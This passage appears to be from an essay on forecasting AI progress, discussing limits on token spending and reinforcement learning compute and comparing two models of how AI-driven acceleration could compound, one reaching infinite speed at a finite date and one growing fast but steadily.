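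Some of the inputs to progress cannot keep growing at their recent rate. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use doubled their spending on tokens in five weeks last summer, to about $7,500 each per day at public prices. If that rate continued for a year, each would be using more than $8 million worth of tokens a day. dprkay estimates that OpenAI could afford only a few more doublings, even if tokens cost it a tenth of the public price. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may also already be too high to double again.

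The most dramatic forecasts assume that faster progress leads to further acceleration. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose that AI has doubled the pace of progress, and that the pace doubles again each time models improve by as much as they used to in two years. The next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The total never exceeds two years, so the curve goes to infinity at a finite date, like the hyperbola in Epoch AI's study.

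Suppose instead that each doubling of the pace requires twice as much progress as the one before. The first still needs two years' worth and takes one year. The second needs four years' worth, but the pace is by then four times the old one, so it also takes a year, as does every later doubling. Progress would still become extremely fast, but not infinitely fast, and people would have much longer to respond. Both assumptions fit a slope ratio of 2 in November 2026 equally well, and they lead to the same prediction for the following year.
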